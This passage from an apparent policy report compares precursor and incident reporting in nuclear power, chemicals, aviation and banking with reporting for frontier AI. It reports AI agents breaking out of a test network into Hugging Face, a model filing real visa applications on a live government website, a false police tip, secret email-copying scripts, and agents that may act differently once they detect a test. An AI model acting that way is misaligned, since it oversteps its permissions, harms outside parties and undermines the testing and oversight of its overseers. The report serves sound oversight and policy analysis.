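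A simple count of incidents barely changes in the year of the disaster, rising from 100 to 101. A board would do better to publish separate counts for each level of severity and describe the worst events individually, but neither step shows how likely a disaster is if none has happened.

The Poisson model can also fail for ordinary incidents because they may not be independent. A flaw in one widely used AI model could harm many people in the same week. If incidents tend to come in batches of five, 20 incidents come from only four separate events, and the uncertainty is more than twice as large as the Poisson formula implies.

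### When last year's rate describes last year's models

If developers replace their AI models every six months, a rate of two incidents a year means one incident per model on average. A model with no incidents in its six months could still have a true rate of up to six a year. A board would not have enough data to judge a model until after people had stopped using it.

Self-driving cars have a milder version of this problem because companies keep updating their software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" for incident data after each major update, since a bad update could suddenly make a car dangerous. Waymo replied that it tests every major update rigorously. Waymo might never accumulate enough miles to show anything about deaths if it reset its count each time, but its old record could hide a new fault if it never did. A reasonable compromise is to give older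 data less weight after a change, though there is no purely statistical way to decide how much less.

The standard of comparison also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the US road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. For most of the AI harms that matter, there isn't even a settled human benchmark.

### What each remedy assumes

Statisticians have several ways to get more out of few events, and each one replaces missing data with an assumption.

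The simplest way to lower the upper limit on the incident rate is to wait longer. Ten years without an incident lower it from 0.6 incidents a year to 0.3, but this assumes that the rate stayed the same throughout, which is implausible for AI models. Controlled tests can produce thousands of trials in a day, but the results apply to real use only if models behave the same way there as in tests.

A board can also pool data across companies. If five developers each go a year without a serious incident, the limit for each one alone is three a year. Pooling their data gives a limit of three a year for all five together, an average of 0.6 each. To apply that average to every developer, a board must assume that they are about equally safe. Otherwise one less safe company could account for all three. Waymo's combined count of deaths and serious injuries relies on a similar assumption, that the same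 share of serious crashes is fatal with and without a human driver. Henry Liu, who studies self-driving cars at the University of Michigan, suspects that this is wrong, because passengers in driverless taxis may be less likely to wear seat belts.

Pooling counts before calculating a limit is also better than adding up separate limits. If a board tracked ten kinds of serious harm and saw none of them in five years, it could rule out a combined rate above 0.6 incidents a year. If it instead calculated a limit of 0.6 for each kind and added them up, its limit would be six incidents a year. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way when people combine figures from the rule of three.

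Bayesian methods combine the data with what people believed beforehand. An analyst starts with a prior, a range of plausible rates with a weight on each, and updates it as data arrive. With one common type of prior that has an average rate of m, the average after T years without an event becomes 1 ÷ (1/m + T). After five years without an incident, an optimist who expected one every 20 years would lower the estimate from 0.05 to 0.04 a year. A pessimist who expected one a year would lower it from 1 to about 0.17. The pessimist's estimate was 20 times the optimist's before the update and is still about four times as high afterwards.

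A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, defended this approach by objecting that Kalra and Paddock had ignored everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without many precautions, which give some confidence in it before it drives. But the contributor accepted that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Engineers understand brakes and sensors well enough to defend a prior. People agree much less about how likely a frontier model is to escape human control, so using their different priors would mostly reproduce that disagreement.

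An analyst must choose a prior even when claiming to know nothing about the rate. After five years without an event, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average rates of 0.2 and 0.1 events a year. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in further calculations. A public board following this advice would publish results under several priors and say whose views each one represents.

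The last remedy is to count precursors, which are more common than the disasters they can lead to. Suppose that AI agents break out of a test network 20 times a year and that one breach in ten ends in serious harm, giving the same two serious incidents a year as before. If better barriers halve the number of breaches, the board can expect ten the next year. A count of 12 or fewer would show a fall, and the board would have a 79 percent chance of seeing a count that low. The calculation is the same as for ten years of serious incidents, but the board needs only one year of data.

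The saving depends on the assumption that one breach in ten still ends in serious harm. If the new barriers stop only clumsy attempts, the agents that get through may be twice as likely to cause serious harm, in which case the number of serious incidents won't fall. The board would have good evidence that there were fewer breaches, but none about whether serious harm had changed. Checking the link between breaches and serious harm requires a record of both precursors and accidents, which the nuclear and aviation industries have had decades to build.

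## Accident and near-miss records in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and banking

No American power reactor has had core damage since the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A count of such accidents would have stayed at zero for more than four decades even if the plants had been getting more dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore also estimates how close individual malfunctions came to damaging a core. Chemical companies, aviation authorities and bank supervisors collect their own warning signs, and these fields have had enough failures to test whether the signs were useful.

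### How the NRC rates a near-accident

In 1978 an expert committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to analyse events that could have led to a serious accident. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme's main purpose is to estimate the combined risk from all US reactors rather than grade each plant.

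The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps. Plant operators must report certain malfunctions, and engineers at a national laboratory read the reports and discard about 85 percent of them. NRC analysts estimate the risk of the rest, using a computer model of the particular plant where necessary. If an event such as a power cut disrupted the plant, they calculate the chance of core damage given that event, called the conditional core damage probability. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

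An event generally counts as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

A simplified example with invented figures shows the calculation. A reactor's fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so pumps have to keep cooling it. If a storm cuts off outside power, two emergency generators can run the pumps, and a steam-driven pump can take over for a while if both generators fail. The core is damaged only if all three backups fail and the crew can't restore power in time.

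| After the storm cuts off outside power | Both generators available | One generator out for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no generator works | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the steam-driven pump fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the crew restores power too late | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of core damage (the three multiplied) | 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000 | 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 |

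Suppose that the same storm hits in both columns, and that in each case a generator starts and nobody is hurt. With one generator out for maintenance, the event is 20 times as serious and counts as a significant precursor. In a similar event in 1996, the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost outside power, and one generator could not supply its part of the plant for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000.

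The left-hand column assumes that the two generators fail independently. If a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, disabled both in one case out of 200, the chance of core damage would triple. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts have thought of everything that could disable several safeguards at once.

The same figures can also be used to rate a broken generator that was never needed. Losing one generator raises the chance of core damage after a power cut by 0.00095. If outside power fails once in 30 years on average and the generator was broken for three months, the expected number of power cuts in that time is 0.25 ÷ 30, or about 0.0083. Multiplying the two gives an increase in the chance of core damage of about 8 in a million, so the fault is a precursor. Most of the precursors listed in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025)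 involved faulty emergency generators.

The NRC's thresholds can exclude a riskier event while including a less risky one. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana forced the reactor to shut down, and the NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million. This did not count as a precursor because the NRC sets a higher threshold for events that upset a plant, to keep fairly routine shutdowns off the list. For Waterford the threshold was 18 in a million. That October, a relief valve at the South Texas plant failed to open, and this counted as a precursor at only 3 in a million, according to the NRC's *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (2025).

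A single assumption can also decide whether an event is reported to Congress. In August 2020 a windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. According to slides from the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the preliminary risk estimate was 1 in 1,000, the threshold for a significant precursor. That estimate assumed outside power would not be restored within 24 hours. The plant's operator and an owners' group sent comments, and the analysts revised that part of the analysis. The final figure in the NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) was 8 in 10,000, which is below the threshold. The operator knew the plant best but also had an interest in a lower number. The NRC published both figures, so outsiders can at least see what changed. It also shared the lessons with the industry in a notice and a public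 webinar.

### What ten years of precursors show

Operators filed 165 reports in 2024. The NRC found nine precursors among them and a tenth through an inspection. It counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began.

The two worst events, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74 precursors. A plain count gives each of them the same weight as a minor generator fault, so the NRC also publishes an index that adds up the risk. Neither the count nor the index had a statistically significant trend over the decade. The NRC takes the lack of any significant increase as a sign that its oversight works, but so few events give only weak support for that conclusion. Even if the number had risen from 33 in the first five years to 41 in the next five, chance could easily explain the difference. Generator faults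 deserve a closer look, since the 16 precursors of this kind in the last three years tied the programme's record.

Engineers cannot check these probabilities against actual core damage, because none has occurred since the programme started, but they can check the separate steps. For example, they test generators regularly, and generators fail often enough for engineers to estimate their reliability. The programme's great strength is that it estimates the probability of an event nobody has observed from events that people observe routinely. The method fails when the model omits the real path to an accident, or when nobody has noticed that a plant is already on that path.

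Targets for such rare events also become less informative over time. The NRC (1999) aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year. The most recent significant precursor on its list dates from 2002, so the old target would have been met every year since, however much the risk from events below the "significant" threshold had changed.

### Davis-Besse had green ratings until workers found the hole

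The 2002 event, at Davis-Besse in Ohio, also tested the NRC's other set of indicators. In April 2000 the agency had introduced its Reactor Oversight Process, which gives each plant a colour on measures such as unplanned shutdowns. Operators submit the figures every quarter and NRC inspectors verify them, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*. Green means performance is as expected, while white, yellow and red mean increasingly serious problems. The NRC's responses to these problems range from extra inspections to suspending the plant's licence.

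A plant is rated white for unplanned shutdowns if it has more than 3 per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year), yellow above 6 and red above 25, according to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, explains in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the agency set the threshold between green and white at the point where 95 percent of reactors had done better in the past. The higher thresholds mostly reflect estimates of risk. Some indicators have no yellow or red level because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk data.

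In March 2002, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel at its Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

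*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the plant had received only green ratings from the start of the new process until the discovery. There had been plenty of signs of a problem. Leakage from unidentified sources had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998. After a repair in 1999, it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, up to four times the old level. NRC staff did not pursue the increase because the leakage was still below the agency's limit of 1 gallon. Workers had seldom cleaned the building's air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 because boric acid kept building up.

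A threshold based on change from the plant's own past levels would have caught the leak years earlier, but it would also have caused more false alarms at other plants. The ratings made matters worse because the NRC regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer and gave plants like Davis-Besse less attention. The new process also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so inspectors stopped including the leak, which was under the limit. A board that rated AI developers could repeat this mistake if it stopped scrutinizing developers because they had good ratings.

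The process worked better at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where indicators and inspectors both signalled a decline. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) praised it in that case, but thought that it let plants stay in the poorer categories for too long. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reported that the NRC put 90 reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second-highest of five categories. The top category would once have included Davis-Besse, and ratings this uniform do little to distinguish one plant from another.

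Inspectors are the main protection against figures that make a plant look better than it is. The NRC also rates its own inspection work. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports a red rating on completion of routine inspections and attributes it to the autumn 2025 government shutdown.

### What the NRC tells Congress

A 1974 law requires the NRC to tell Congress about "abnormal occurrences", events it considers significant for public health or safety. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists nine, none of them at a nuclear power plant. Four were medical events, and one was the loss of a radioactive source used in industry.

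Two of the nine had happened in earlier years. In a memo to the commissioners, King (2026), in *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, explained that staff overlooked one, at a Kansas City hospital in fiscal 2023, until July 2025. A contractor did not recognise the other, from fiscal 2024, until January 2026. Both were already in the NRC's database, so the delay came from the regulator's sorting. The totals reported for those earlier years were therefore too low, and readers comparing them could not have known. An AI safety board would need staff to read incident reports as well as a rule requiring companies to file them.

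### Texas City and the four tiers

On 23 March 2005 operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring about 180. BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In January 2007 the panel faulted BP for treating falling injury rates as evidence of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control.

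Earlier incidents at the plant were a better warning than injury rates. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2007 that the same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents before the explosion, and that the liquid level in the tower had run high in most earlier start-ups. The company had not investigated these events. They were direct precursors to the explosion, and any one of them might have exposed the fault with much less harm.

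The Chemical Safety Board called for an industry standard, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published Recommended Practice 754. It sorts process safety indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A leak that puts someone in hospital | The public |
| 2 | Smaller releases | A leak above a lower set quantity | The public |
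| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower filled above its safe limit | The company |
| 4 | Work that keeps safeguards sound | Overdue inspections of alarms | The company |

Tiers 1 and 2 have standard definitions, so companies can be compared. But the overfilled tower at Texas City would have belonged in tier 3 before anything escaped, and each site chooses its own tier 3 measures and safe limits. Publishing the results is not part of the practice, so outsiders mostly see events in which a barrier has already failed. They also can't test whether tier 3 counts predict serious releases, because a single refinery has too few of them to show a link and outsiders can't pool the data across refineries.

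The denominator is imperfect too. The practice expresses tier 1 and 2 events as a rate per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 people work in a year. Working hours are easy to count, but they measure staffing rather than how much hazardous material a site handles. If a refinery replaced workers with machines, its rate would rise even if the number of leaks stayed the same. Dividing AI incidents by the developer's number of employees would make even less sense.

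### The close calls over Washington

Just before 9 pm on 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter half a mile away from it (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026). All 67 people on board the two aircraft died.

Within six weeks, the investigators had found records of 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, about 13 a day (KBIA, 2025). There were 944,179 commercial flights in that period. In 85 cases, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

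The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages US airspace, could have reviewed all of this data before the accident. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The Dayton Daily News' *Close calls at Washington DC airport raise questions* found that outside aviation experts, and apparently lawmakers, had not known how common close calls were.

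The NTSB adopted its final report in January 2026 and blamed the collision partly on the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path. It also cited the FAA's failure to regularly review its routes and the available data, and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Poor information sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department contributed, FedScoop reported. The investigators made 33 recommendations, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

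Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. Someone who saw 15,214 events and no collision could have concluded that pilots and controllers were keeping aircraft apart. The total also depends heavily on how close aircraft must come to count as an event, since the stricter distances reduce it to 85. A fair test would be to compare the airport with others that have helicopter traffic, or to check whether the closest calls clustered in one place.

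Still, the FAA could have acted on two very close passes a month without a precise probability. But no set number of close calls required anyone to review the route. NY1 (2025) reported that in March 2025 Homendy called the distances between aircraft on that route "an intolerable risk to aviation safety", and the NTSB urged the FAA to close it whenever planes were using the runways it passed. The NTSB based this recommendation on almost the same data that had existed on the morning of the accident.

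### Credit booms and banking crises

Banking crises are rare in any one country, but economists can pool data from many countries. The best-known warning sign is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is household and business debt as a percentage of a country's yearly output (its GDP), minus the long-run trend of that percentage. If debt is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 144 percent, the gap is 6 points. A large positive gap suggests that lending has grown faster than borrowers' ability to repay.

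Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, tested the gap in *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability* (2002). They used 38 crises in 34 countries since 1960 and calculated each year's trend only from data up to that year, as a supervisor at the time would have had to. A gap above 4 points came before nearly 80 percent of the crises. It also gave a false alarm about 18 percent of the time.

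These rates are less useful than they sound because crises are rare. Suppose a crisis begins in 3 percent of years. In 1,000 years of data from different countries, the gap would signal about 24 of 30 crises, but it would raise about 175 false alarms in the 970 quiet years. Only one alarm in eight would be followed by a crisis. Some of the false alarms are merely early, since a boom can last for years before it ends in a crisis. But a supervisor who waited for certainty would lose the time the warning was meant to provide.

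A weak signal can justify a modest precaution. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide for how much extra capital banks should build up in a boom to absorb losses in a crisis. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points, then rises linearly to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. A false alarm costs banks and borrowers money, but far less than closing banks would.

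Supervisors do not have to follow the guide, and they have had reasons to depart from it. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl of the US Federal Reserve showed in 2011 that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap, mainly because the trend is hard to estimate until more years of data arrive. A boom also raises the trend, which lowers the gap in later years. The UK gap stayed negative for years after the 2008 crisis, and the Bank of England required a buffer anyway. The gap also misses some causes of crises. German and Swiss banks got into serious trouble in 2008 because they had lost money on American mortgages, although there had been no lending boom at home.

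### Which of the conditions AI meets

A precursor is most useful when people know how it leads to the accident, operators have to report it, the technology stays the same long enough for people to learn from it, and someone has to act once the precursor reaches a set level. The fields differ in which of these conditions they meet.

| | Known path | Mandatory reporting | Stable technology | Action tied to a threshold |
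|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemicals | Mostly | Not for tier 3 and 4 | Yes | Left to each company |
| Close calls over Washington | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bank credit | Only in outline | Yes | Fairly | Yes, as a guide |
| Frontier AI | For some harms | Only in part | No | Mostly set by developers |

The steps by which an AI agent could break out of a test network are fairly clear. Engineers can list the barriers between the agent and another company's servers and measure how often each one fails. They should be careful about multiplying these failure rates as the NRC does because, unlike a failed reactor pump, an agent stopped at one barrier may look for another way through. The measured rates can also change when the agent works out that it is in a test. For slow harms such as an erosion of public trust, nobody has a sequence of steps to track.

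Developers still decide for themselves whether to disclose many of the most informative near misses. The Washington data came from a voluntary system, so voluntary reports can be enough to reveal a hazard, but they are much weaker evidence of a trend. The NRC reserves fines mainly for offences such as wilfully misreporting required information, which gives operators a reason to report problems.

Stable technology is the condition AI is furthest from meeting. The NRC can compare precursors over ten years because many of the same reactors ran throughout. In AI, an estimate that one breach in ten leads to serious harm might be out of date before a board had seen enough breaches to check it. Researchers study rare banking crises by pooling data from many countries, but there are no past AI catastrophes to pool. Different countries also use the same few models, so ten countries without a disaster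 would be much weaker evidence of safety than ten independent cases. A board could use AI precursors to find faults in current systems, but it should be wary of publishing them as a long-run trend.

A threshold for action is the easiest condition to meet, because it requires agreement rather than more data. A board could require an outside investigation whenever an agent gets through the barrier of a test network, and a wider review if that happens three times in a quarter. These thresholds would be partly arbitrary, like the line between green and white ratings for reactors. The board would also need to regularly compare each developer's results with that developer's past results, because under a fixed limit the leak at Davis-Besse grew fourfold without anyone having to explain it.

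## Incident records for AI systems in use and under test

Most published counts of AI incidents come from news reports, because until recently hardly any developer had to tell a regulator when something went wrong. The totals have risen steeply, but we can learn little about frontier AI from them. Several governments now require companies to report incidents, though California's law did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

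### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems did harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether to publish it (Wei and Heim, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2026). The database uses a broad meaning of "AI". In one week of September 2026, the editors added an incident involving an Australian medical transcription tool that wrote a false claim of drug use into a patient's record. They also added incidents involving two American police officers who had used a licence-plate reading system to track an estranged wife and a girlfriend.

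The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mainly on software to scan news articles from around the world and group those about the same event. It classifies an event that caused harm as an incident, and one that could plausibly have led to harm as a hazard.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor recorded 435 in its busiest month, at the start of 2026, which is more than the database recorded in all of 2025. The monitor's recent average was above 300 a month. Both sets of figures appear in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Both projects track incidents worldwide, so the gap must come from how they find and define incidents.

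Even the count for a single database and year can change. Voice&Data (2026) reported in January 2026 that Cybernews researchers had found 346 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. The later count is higher by 16, probably because the editors added more incidents after that analysis. They often add old cases. In September 2026 they entered a Kansas police case that local television had reported in 2022, and an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich. The attacker's reported use of ChatGPT to plan the attack came out in the indictment. The 2025 figure will therefore probably keep growing. A fair comparison between years would use counts taken at the same interval after each year ended, such as three months.

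The rise from 233 to 362 is too large to be due to chance if the incidents were independent, but it does not show that AI systems became more dangerous. People may have used AI more, journalists may have covered it more, or editors may have found a larger share of the coverage.

Changes in coverage could easily produce a rise of this size because the database captures so little of the harm. Cybernews counted 132 fraud cases among the 346 incidents, while the FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in the same year. Even if every fraud case in the database was American and matched one complaint, the database covered only about 0.6 percent of the complaints. If the editors had found 1 percent, they would have recorded 224 fraud cases with no increase in the number of victims.

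Readers can also learn little about frontier models from the totals. Deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents, and another 37 involved violent or unsafe content. Most entries did not name an AI system. ChatGPT appeared in 35, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. These counts probably reflect how many people use each system as much as how safe it is.

The databases are more useful as catalogues, which a standing board could read to learn about new kinds of harm and decide which ones to survey properly. Wei and Heim call them a good first step, but find that they often lack the information needed to explain why a system failed. Most of the AI Incident Database's main contributors come from civil society and cannot see developers' records. The American directory of dam failures, by contrast, includes material from federal programmes and dam engineers. Eight of the nine industries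 Wei and Heim studied have reporting systems besides independent databases.

### What the law requires companies to report

In November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea required incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's 2023 rule requires companies to report illegal content.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

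- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
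- A model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report.

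Amendments to the bill limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Excluding events without harm removed most of the precursors, so California's count is more likely to stay at or near zero. Developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally, but the summaries they send to the state are confidential.

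SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services, starting on 1 January 2027, to produce a yearly report that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details. This report will be the closest thing the United States has to an official indicator of frontier AI harm, but the first edition could easily include none of the events that made headlines in 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But the EU does not require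 an independent investigation, and developers do not have to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Ziosi et al. (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Each new law makes it harder to count the total number of incidents. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Similarly, if a company reported an AI incident to three states, it could be counted three times in their combined total. A shared reference number for each incident would prevent this.

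### Federal definitions and the White House process

On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued joint voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It defines incidents by what the agent does instead of by the harm that follows. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the official terms are "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss".

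In a control incident, agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the agent's task or keeping humans in charge of it. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, though an event can be both.

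The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. The exclusion is reasonable because an agent that obeys an attacker and an agent that crosses a boundary on its own need different remedies. But an investigator may not know at first which of these happened. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article in which a security company's expert raised this objection. A board that used the federal definition would need a category for incidents whose cause is still unknown, and would have to revise its counts as investigations ended.

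Voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA calls for companies to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In November, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST was also considering guidance on misuse and malfunctions.

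Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Within days it declared that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* noted that the available account did not cover how anyone would check compliance or what sanctions companies might face. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that, at its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a reporting process.

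The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As of December 2026, AI companies have federal definitions but no settled federal process to follow.

### How the rules apply to the events of 2026

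The table applies the Californian and federal definitions to five events. California officials decided the first case under SB 53. The other answers are readings of the definitions, not official rulings.

| Event | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Control incident under the federal guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face during a test (July) | No | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications on a live government website (May and August) | No, nobody was hurt | Yes |
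| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip (July) | No, nobody was hurt | Probably |
| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly but never runs them (disclosed in November) | Probably not | A near miss |
| An OpenAI model puts a document online and then cites it as a source (May) | Probably not | Unclear |

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The break-in killed or injured no one, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had earlier described its scope more broadly. A press release on the California State Senate website gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of what companies would have to report.

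According to Mission Local, the law also missed cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems, and one in which autonomous agents took over a German website. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI has since asked for such an update, which would require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential data.

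The federal definition covers the break-in because nobody told the agents to leave the test network, but not everyone thinks it shows a loss of control. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words such as "rogue". In her view, people were mistaking a faulty reward for autonomy, on a task that the developers had set and given the models access to do. Her objection to the language is fair, but it matters less for a count, because an operator has to fix a breached barrier whether the agent was pursuing its own goal or a badly specified score.

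The visa applications raise the question of what to count as one incident. Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there, once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. A board could record this as 20 incidents, as two or as one. Counting 20 would be right for measuring the burden on the department, but counting one might be better for tracking faults, since the same gap in the test probably explains all the applications.

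Totals quoted for 2026 vary for similar reasons. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. By his own tally from company reports and other documented cases, the number was probably over 80.

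The false police tip shows that a reporting deadline can fail to prevent most of a delay. An Anthropic model sent the tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic detected it 72 days later, in late September, and told the police in early October. If SB 53 had covered the event, its 15-day deadline would have run from detection, so Anthropic could have met it even though the police had held a false tip for more than two months. Requiring developers to review their agents' outside communications every week would shorten the delay much more than a stricter deadline would.

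Other cases took about as long. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. A board publishing its second-quarter count in July 2026 would have missed OpenAI's German website case, which happened in May but was not connected to the company by Reuters until September.

The victims of an incident sometimes notice it first. Hugging Face had detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. But victims can't always tell that an AI system was involved, and the federal guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. A TechRadar writer objects that the guidance leaves out the victims, who were doing neither. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from everyone likely to know about incidents, and give pesticide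 injuries as an example. Farm workers, doctors, poison centres and several government agencies all report these injuries, because no single group sees most of them.

### GovAI's recommendations and OpenAI's disclosure scheme

GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents broke into. Reporting laws already existed in several places, so they evidently had important gaps. The brief makes seven recommendations:

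1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
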